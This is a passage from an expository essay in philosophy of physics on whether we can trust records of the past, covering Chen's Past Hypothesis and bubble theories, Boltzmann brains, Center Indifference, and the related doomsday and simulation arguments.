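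Elga resolves the puzzle by asking how likely the experience was under each hypothesis. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see those words, you should conclude that you took it, without needing to trust your eyesight. If the drug instead makes people see 100 random characters, a sensible label is strong evidence that you did not take it, though something else may be wrong, such as a mislabelled bottle.

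The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. Random brains plausibly have a much wider range of experiences than humans do, so an orderly experience like yours is far less likely for a random brain than for a human in a universe too small to produce Boltzmann brains. You may therefore end up confident that you are human and that the universe is small, even if you accept a principle of indifference. On less plausible assumptions, you should conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain. That conclusion is not unstable either, because it rests on your experience being likelier if you are one, and not on trusting your memories.

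Elga's argument is about Boltzmann brains and does not help us rule out bubbles. MEH' allows only orderly macrostates, so orderly experience does not count against it. If Elga is right, Chen may not have needed to move to 500 years, and the shortest bubbles are possible again, along with the more radical scepticism. But a defender of those bubbles would still have to explain why we should believe the dynamical laws without trusting any record of an experiment, the difficulty Rovelli and Wolpert raise.

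### A low prior for the rival

We could avoid the conclusion by giving T_F* a very low prior. Chen writes that this is "what I would like to do in practice", but he wants a principle that justifies it, since we cannot always dismiss a sceptical conclusion just because we dislike it. The usual principle is simplicity. A theory on which an evil demon deceives us has to describe the demon and how it acts, so it is more complex than the ordinary view of the world. T_F* contains nothing comparable, only the same laws and a self-locating rule.

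Barry Loewer suggested to Chen that T_F* is conspiratorial because, under it, the universe is nearly always in equilibrium, yet we happen to live in a rare orderly region that hides this from us. Chen replies that T_M* also puts us in a rare orderly region of a universe mostly in equilibrium. He thinks that when we are right to distrust conspiratorial theories, it may just be because they are complex.

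*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen 2022, published in *Noûs* in 2025) gives the example of "superdeterministic" theories, which explain certain quantum correlations by denying that the particles' properties are statistically independent of the measurements experimenters choose. Such a theory would have to yield the right correlations whether the experimenters chose their settings using the digits of π or the letters of Act V of *Hamlet*, and it is hard to see how any simple law could ensure that. The Past Hypothesis is also very restrictive, but it is easy to state.

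Loewer also suggests that T_F* is "gruesome". The word comes from Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which in one common version applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. The 500-year rule likewise implies that history was radically different before a certain date. Chen finds the suggestion intriguing but does not know how to develop it, and he thinks that NPH also has turning points, though they are further away.

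Chen's later account of simplicity offers little help with this objection. It explains why we prefer F = ma to a law that matches it until some date and then becomes a complicated formula, because the law that changes is less simple. But in a 500-year bubble F = ma holds throughout, and only the direction of entropy changes. On Chen's account, simple laws can produce a complicated history. We would need a separate principle about histories or self-locating rules to penalise T_F* for its turning point.

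Albert suggested another approach to Chen in correspondence, which is to take the normal procedures of scientific inference as given, because science works well, and adopt whatever rule vindicates them. Doing so may require NPH and exclude MEH'. This approach would settle the matter, but it assumes that inferences about the remote past are reliable, which is the point in dispute.

### How far back the evidence reaches

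We could also reject E as too narrow. If our evidence includes the state of the universe at the Big Bang, it strongly favours T_M*. Chen replies that we infer such facts from theories. If we could know the state of the universe 14 billion years ago without a theory, then by symmetry we should also know its state 14 billion years from now, which nobody believes. The philosopher Huw Price calls treating the past and future differently in this way a temporal "double standard".

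We remember yesterday and not tomorrow, so some asymmetry in our evidence seems legitimate. Chen's 500-year reply allows for this asymmetry, but on the grounds that opponents who raise the instability objection already assume a few centuries of reliable records. He does not argue for that assumption himself, and direct memory covers only a lifetime.

Wolpert and colleagues show what depends on the choice of evidence. They treat the entropy of the universe, x, as a random process that obeys the rule

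P(x at t + k = a | x at t = b) = P(x at t − k = a | x at t = b)

If entropy has the value b now, it is just as likely to have had the value a some time ago as to have it the same length of time from now. This rule comes from Boltzmann's H theorem, but the theorem does not specify which known value of entropy to start from. If we fix only the present value, entropy rises toward both the past and the future, and we are a fluctuation. If we fix only the value at the Big Bang, we get the Past Hypothesis, and if we fix only the value in the year 1000, we get a bubble.

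They argue that each of these choices is arbitrary. Good Bayesian reasoning uses everything we have strong reason to believe, so we should fix both the present value and the Big Bang value. Doing so rules out the hypothesis that we are at the lowest point of a fluctuation, although for some values entropy would have been slightly higher in the very recent past than it is now. They add that before cosmologists had evidence of the Big Bang, scientists should have taken the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as seriously as the second law.

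But our evidence about the Big Bang consists of present observations, such as the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky. T_F* and T_M* give these observations the same probability, so they favour T_M* only if we already trust them as records. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because our evidence for the second law consists of records, and records themselves depend on the second law. Similarly, a beach preserves meaningful footprints only if the waves have first smoothed the sand. Rovelli and Wolpert consider the circularity unavoidable and harmless as long as the resulting picture is coherent and makes good predictions. But a 500-year bubble can also be coherent, so coherence alone does not tell us how far back to trust our records.

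The last response Chen considers is that fluctuations may be impossible in our universe, in which case there are no bubbles. He imagines being 60% confident that they are impossible. That leaves a probability of 0.4 that they are possible, and half of it goes to T_F*, which still has a probability of 0.2. To reduce this to 0.01, we would have to be 98% confident that fluctuations are impossible, and physicists have not settled the question.

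### Simplicity and a mirror-image future

Some people will still say that the Past Hypothesis deserves a higher prior because it is simpler than its rival. Dogramaci argues that this would save our beliefs about the past only by ruining our beliefs about the future. The argument does not depend on self-locating probability, since we can suppose that every hypothesis contains the same number of observers with our evidence. It also assumes that we have hands, live among real things and can trust what we recall of our surroundings.

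Dogramaci starts from the fact that a uniform prior over microstates makes the Past Hypothesis improbable even given our evidence. We need a reason to use a different prior, and it must be at least partly a priori, because we cannot judge what any evidence supports until we have a prior. One good reason to reject complete uniformity is that if we treat every sequence of coin tosses as equally probable, we cannot learn from any run of heads that the coin is biased. But a prior can allow this kind of learning without favouring the Past Hypothesis. The remaining option is to appeal to simplicity, Dogramaci's label for whatever intrinsic features might justify giving a hypothesis a high prior.

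The Past Hypothesis faces a problem from its time-reversed counterpart, Dogramaci's Future Hypothesis, which says that the universe will be in a state of very low entropy as far in the future as the Big Bang is in the past. The Future Hypothesis has the same intrinsic features as the Past Hypothesis, so it should have the same prior probability. Because the laws are reversible, it also seems to make our present evidence just as likely. By Bayes's theorem, the two hypotheses are then equally probable given our evidence. They are compatible, and if both are true, entropy is at its peak today and will fall from now on, so adults will shrink into children and omelettes will turn back into eggs.

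A future state might explain the order we see, just as a past state could. Dogramaci asks us to imagine pool balls rolling slowly on a frictionless table, most of them on one side. We would normally suppose that someone had racked them together and broken them with a weak shot. But the laws of physics equally allow the balls to be on their way to a neat rack, and that future state would make their present positions just as likely.

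A better objection is that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis predicts and the Future Hypothesis does not fit so well. Dogramaci concedes this but replies that the two hypotheses are compatible, and that the real choice is between two complete histories. Both include the Past Hypothesis and all our evidence, including the melting ice, but entropy will fall in the future in only one of them. Each fits the evidence perfectly, so we must choose between them by their priors. If the Past Hypothesis is preferable to Chen's bubble because it posits low entropy at more times, the history with a low-entropy future should be preferable for the same reason.

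A defender of the Mentaculus Theory can resist this last step by preferring the Past Hypothesis for a different reason. The Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate together already make a low-entropy future overwhelmingly improbable, so anyone who wants such a future must add a second special condition, and a theory with only one is simpler. But a defender who counts conditions must also show that T_F*, which does not include the Past Hypothesis, is not simpler than the Mentaculus Theory. The best argument is that T_F* still has to describe M(0).

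*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* seems at first to offer stronger support for the Past Hypothesis. Chen argues there that simplicity is a guide to which propositions are laws, not to which are true. For example, a theory that allows all the spacetimes allowed by Einstein's equation for general relativity, plus a few random ones, is at least as likely to be true, since it is true whenever Einstein's equation is. But Einstein's equation is simpler, so it is more likely to be a *law*. Chen uses the same principle to explain why we should choose the Past Hypothesis as a law over an exact description of the universe's first microstate, which would be enormously complicated.

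Laws must be true, so a strong reason to think the Past Hypothesis is a law would also be a strong reason to believe in a low-entropy past. But Dogramaci points out that choosing between a macrostate and a microstate is different from making the comparison with a bubble. Dogramaci adds that the Future Hypothesis could be a law about how the universe ends, just as the Past Hypothesis is a law about how it began. The principle that one condition is simpler than two may answer this second point, but it does not show that T_M* is simpler than T_F*.

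Dogramaci sees three ways out. The first is to allow any coherent set of priors, but then believing in a flat Earth would be just as rational. The second is to extrapolate from the rising entropy we observe in melting ice and drifting smoke to the whole universe today, and then to its entire history. Dogramaci considers this a weak basis for cosmology. The third is to find an a priori reason to give a low prior to any history in which entropy changes direction. Such a reason would count against both Chen's bubble and the Future Hypothesis, but Dogramaci thinks nobody has adequately developed one.

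Dogramaci prefers, as the "least bad" way out, to deny that the fundamental laws are reversible. In GRW-style theories, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, quantum states collapse spontaneously at random, and this process works differently in the two directions of time. Dogramaci hopes such laws would stop us from running Boltzmann's reasoning backwards to a high-entropy past. Albert holds that we would need the Past Hypothesis even with such laws. Dogramaci is also uncomfortable with settling a question of physics by a wish to avoid scepticism, since experiments might support reversible laws.

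## The same choice in the doomsday and simulation arguments

Chen's two theories give opposite accounts of our past because they use different rules about where in time we are. Two better-known arguments depend on rules of the same kind. According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because in a much longer history we would be unusually early. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, if most people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations, we probably do too. Chen discusses neither argument, so the parallels with the Near Past Hypothesis (NPH) and its rival MEH' are not his. But Adlam lists Chen's paper alongside work on the simulation hypothesis and Boltzmann brains as an example of reasoning that relies on self-locating credences.

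### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Chen borrows one case from this literature, Adam Elga's story of Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he learns that the Philosophy Defense Force has made a duplicate of him on Earth, with exactly the same experiences. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he performs the actions that Dr. Evil would take to deactivate the battlestation and surrender. If Dr. Evil thinks he may well be the duplicate, he has a strong reason to surrender. Chen uses the story to show that beliefs about one's location have consequences. Someone who came to believe that they were a Boltzmann brain would have a similar reason to stop believing that they had parents.

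Elga thinks Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be either person. His argument, as Adlam presents it, uses a biased coin. Al and his duplicate, Dup, fall asleep, a coin with a 10% chance of heads is in the air, and afterwards both wake. In a variant, only one of them wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is Dup. He should still think heads 10% likely. Now let a be the probability, in the original case, that you are Al. If the coin is independent of who you are, and the 10% carries over from the variant, then

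0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

The only solution is a = 0.5.

Adlam denies that the 10% carries over to the original case. In the variant, the two remaining possibilities are different courses of events, and the coin toss determines which one happens. In the original case, Al and Dup both wake however the coin lands, and no physical process determines which of them is you. Adlam calls this "pure" self-locating uncertainty and argues that our intuitions about probability come almost entirely from cases like the variant, such as waking without an alarm and wondering what time it is.

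### Weak and strong indifference

Elga's conclusion is an instance of Center Indifference, which Dogramaci and colleagues divide into two forms. The weak form requires you to think yourself equally likely to be any of the people in a world who share your evidence. The strong form requires the probabilities you start with, before you take any evidence into account, to be equal for every person-at-a-time in a world, whatever their evidence.

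Neither form compares people in different possible worlds. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), David Builes quotes Elga's name for a principle that does make this comparison, "ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE". That principle would make you as confident that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world as that you are an ordinary person in this one.

The weak form is enough for the last step of the simulation argument. Bostrom's earlier steps, which concern technology and motives, imply that simulated people will vastly outnumber the rest unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can simulate minds in huge numbers, or nearly all choose not to. Given that you live in a world with one unsimulated person and 999 simulated people who all have exactly your experiences, the weak form gives you a 99.9% probability of being simulated.

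You could still avoid the conclusion by rejecting the theory that predicts so many simulations, but Dogramaci and colleagues describe an odd consequence of doing this as a general policy. If engineers were close to perfecting a way to keep deceived brains in vats, someone who accepts indifference and is sure of not being deceived would have to be very confident that the technology will fail or that humanity will end first. The weak form covers only people with the same evidence, so you could also obey it and avoid the conclusion by starting out almost certain that nobody else has your exact experiences.

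Chen's assumptions would stop the simulation argument earlier, because he takes our evidence to include real surroundings, which a simulated person arguably lacks. Builes agrees that if your evidence includes the fact that you have hands, Center Indifference does not require you to consider being a brain in a vat. But that evidence does not exclude a "Boltzmann planet" or a "Boltzmann galaxy", where people do have hands. Including facts about our bodies and surroundings in our evidence therefore works better against simulations than against Boltzmann bubbles.

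### The doomsday sum

The weak form does not yield the doomsday argument, because we know that about 100 billion people were born before us, and people much earlier or later in the order of births do not share that evidence. The argument needs a prior that covers everyone who ever lives, which the strong form provides. It also needs a rule for how a world's population size affects the probability that we are in it.

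The self-sampling assumption divides each world's probability equally among its people. Suppose the total number of humans who ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and we consider these equally likely before thinking about our birth rank. Counting each life once, the probabilities of having our rank are

P(our rank | 200 billion) = 1 / 200 billion

P(our rank | 200 trillion) = 1 / 200 trillion

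The evidence favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to about 99.9%.

The self-indication assumption cancels this effect by making you more likely to exist in a world with more people. In the version that Dogramaci and colleagues use, each person in a world gets 1/N of that world's probability, where N is the largest population considered. The rest goes to the possibility that you never exist. Here N is 200 trillion, so if there are only 200 billion humans, you had a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. Your existence therefore favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, which offsets the 1,000 to 1 by which your birth rank favours the smaller one and returns the odds to even.

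Both assumptions have unwelcome consequences. Dogramaci and colleagues show that self-sampling distorts our expectations about fair coins. Suppose you wake in a red room on Sunday, before a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you will wake once more, in a green room. If it lands tails, you will wake twice more, both times in a green room. Heads has a probability of 1/2, which self-sampling divides equally between two awakenings, so the Sunday awakening gets 1/4. Tails has three awakenings, so the Sunday awakening gets 1/6. Self-sampling therefore implies that if you see red, you should be 60% confident that the coin will land heads, although nobody has tossed it yet.

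Self-indication favours hypotheses with large populations before we consider any other evidence. Bostrom objects that a "presumptuous philosopher" could use it to settle a question in physics without waiting for the experiment. Adlam thinks it would be presumptuous to settle such a question with any purely self-locating credences, whichever rule they came from.

### Self-indication and time's arrow

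The economist Robin Hanson accepts this consequence and applies it to the arrow of time in *Self-Indication Solves Time-Asymmetry*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He starts from eternal inflation, a cosmological theory in which a small region that meets certain conditions produces infinitely many large regions with an arrow of time like ours. Very few small regions meet the conditions, so we need to explain why the universe is big enough to contain even one. If we accept self-indication, we should expect a universe with nearly as many observers as possible, which Hanson thinks would be big enough.

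Hanson's explanation also requires that most observers in such a universe live in regions like ours. He says only that this seems to be so. But if the universe produces Boltzmann brains or bubbles, a larger universe may contain more of those too, and self-indication does not favour ordinary observers over them.

Chen's comparison leaves out population size because MEH' makes the likelihoods equal by construction. If we added self-indication and counted only the people each rule allows us to be, the result could favour the Fluctuation Theory, because over a long enough history its bubbles would hold far more people than a single first epoch. Chen does not consider this combination, and it would disappoint anyone who hoped self-indication would rescue our beliefs about the past.

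### The dispute over indifference

Builes defends Center Indifference with two arguments. We often prefer one theory to another because it is simpler or explains more. But two people in the same world with the same evidence can agree on every fact about that world and still not know which of them they are. Someone occupies each position either way, so simplicity gives neither person a reason to think they are in one position rather than the other.

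His second argument is that bias leads to strange disagreements. Suppose you and your duplicate know that whoever is in room 2 is about to be tortured. If you think you are probably in room 1, your duplicate thinks the same, so you disagree about who is in danger even though you have the same evidence. Adlam replies that this is a fault only if there is a single rational answer, which is the point in dispute.

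If Builes is right, NPH faces a more serious problem than MEH', because most of the people who share evidence E in a long-lived universe live in small bubbles. Builes offers presentism, the view that only the present exists, as a way to avoid this problem. If a "world" is everything that exists, people at other times do not belong to ours, and indifference does not apply to them. A presentist could then ignore future Boltzmann brains and, it seems, future simulations. But even if Center Indifference does not apply to people at other times, that is not a reason to accept NPH.

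Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, which appeared in print in 2025, argue that Center Indifference has absurd consequences. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your evidence E are Boltzmann brains. On Center Indifference, H makes it more probable that you are one of them. By Bayes's theorem, H must then be more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer. But a Boltzmann brain's evidence is random, they argue, so it cannot support H, which is improbable to begin with. Therefore

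P(H | E, and you are an ordinary observer) < P(H | E, and you are a Boltzmann brain) < 1/2

This would mean that even if you assume you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses, nothing you see could make H probable, not even a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

John Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, accepts the first inequality but not the second. H is about the brains that have your evidence, and some evidence is much easier to get by chance than by observation. Suppose you have sampled 1,000 brains with orderly experiences, and a machine that counts the Boltzmann brains among them displays 1,000. If there is only one Boltzmann brain for every 1,000 ordinary observers, a reliable observer has less than one chance in 10^3000 of seeing that number. A Boltzmann brain that seems to see such a display has one chance in 1,001 of seeing it, since every number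 from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. So if any brain has this evidence, it is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, even though Boltzmann brains are rare. H can then be very probable for a Boltzmann brain with evidence E, and the absurd result does not follow.

Pittard's reply persuaded Dogramaci and Schoenfield, who accept in a 2026 draft with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that the earlier arguments gave no new reason to reject indifference. All four still think the sceptical consequences of indifference are a good reason to look for an alternative.

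### A bias against deceived observers

The alternative they examine is Center Bias, the norm that made a fair coin only 35% likely to land heads. In that case an undeceived person lives on Monday, and the person who lives on Tuesday, after the toss, is deceived only if the coin lands heads. Dogramaci and colleagues try to keep the coin fair by combining the bias with self-sampling or self-indication. With the same tenfold discount for deceived people as before, the starting probabilities are:

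| Possibility | Self-sampling with bias | Self-indication with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you live on Monday | 45.5% | 25% |
| Heads, and you live on Tuesday (deceived) | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Tails, and you live on Monday | 25% | 25% |
| Tails, and you live on Tuesday | 25% | 25% |
| Heads, and you never exist | 0% | 22.5% |

Under self-sampling, heads and tails each start at 50%. If you then learn that it is Monday, the probability of heads rises to 45.5 / (45.5 + 25), or about 65%, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet. This is the same effect as in the doomsday argument, because the deceived person gets so little weight that a future containing one is almost like a future containing nobody.

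Self-indication does better. The coin is fair both at the start and for someone who knows that it is Monday. The 35% returns only for someone who knows that they exist but not what day it is.

Even so, Center Bias allows a kind of self-manipulation. Suppose your eyes are closed and you know that the wall in front of you will look red. It is probably red, but there is a small chance that trick lighting will fool you. The bias applies only after you open your eyes, because the lighting can't deceive you until you look. You could therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking, even though you knew in advance exactly what you would see.

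It is also hard to define who counts as deceived. A natural definition, that people are deceived if the beliefs that are rational for them are badly wrong, is circular because Center Bias is supposed to determine which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues mention that we could instead use physics and declare that people in the universe's early epoch are far more likely than later ones. This would be a milder version of NPH. They call it a "brute force solution" and do not recommend it.

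### Choosing between biased rules

Srednicki and Hartle proposed testing a cosmological theory jointly with a xerographic distribution, their term for a rule about our location. Chen's strengthened theories are pairs of this kind. He does not apply the method to doomsday, but the same numbers show how much depends on the choice of rule:

| Total number of humans | Rule about our place | Probability of our birth rank |
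|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | Anyone, equally | 1 in 200 billion |
| 200 trillion | Anyone, equally | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 200 trillion | Anyone among the first 200 billion | 1 in 200 billion |
| 200 billion | Anyone except the first tenth | 1 in 180 billion |
| 200 trillion | Anyone except the first tenth | 0 |

If we combine the larger total with the rule that we are among the first 200 billion people, our birth rank is equally likely on both totals and no longer favours the smaller one. MEH' equalises the likelihoods for the Fluctuation Theory in the same way. But someone else could assume that we are not in the first tenth of humanity, which sounds at least as reasonable and would make the larger total impossible. Anyone who avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion by assuming that we are early has to explain why that assumption is better.

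We face a similar choice in the simulation argument. We could accept that simulated people vastly outnumber the rest and add a rule that we are not simulated. A rival could instead add a rule that we live in an orderly simulation that began 500 years ago, and could design that rule to make our experiences just as probable. Adlam would allow either rule, because on this view being confident that we are simulated is just as permissible as being confident that we are not. The argument would then establish very little, but neither side could call the other irrational.

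One argument for excluding the rival rule is that inquiry requires us to assume we are not deceived. If life in a simulation is a form of deception, that is a reason to favour the unsimulated. It does not help against the doomsday argument, because people born in the distant future need not be deceived about anything. To resist that argument, we would need a different reason to think that we are early, or we could accept self-indication along with its preference for crowded universes.
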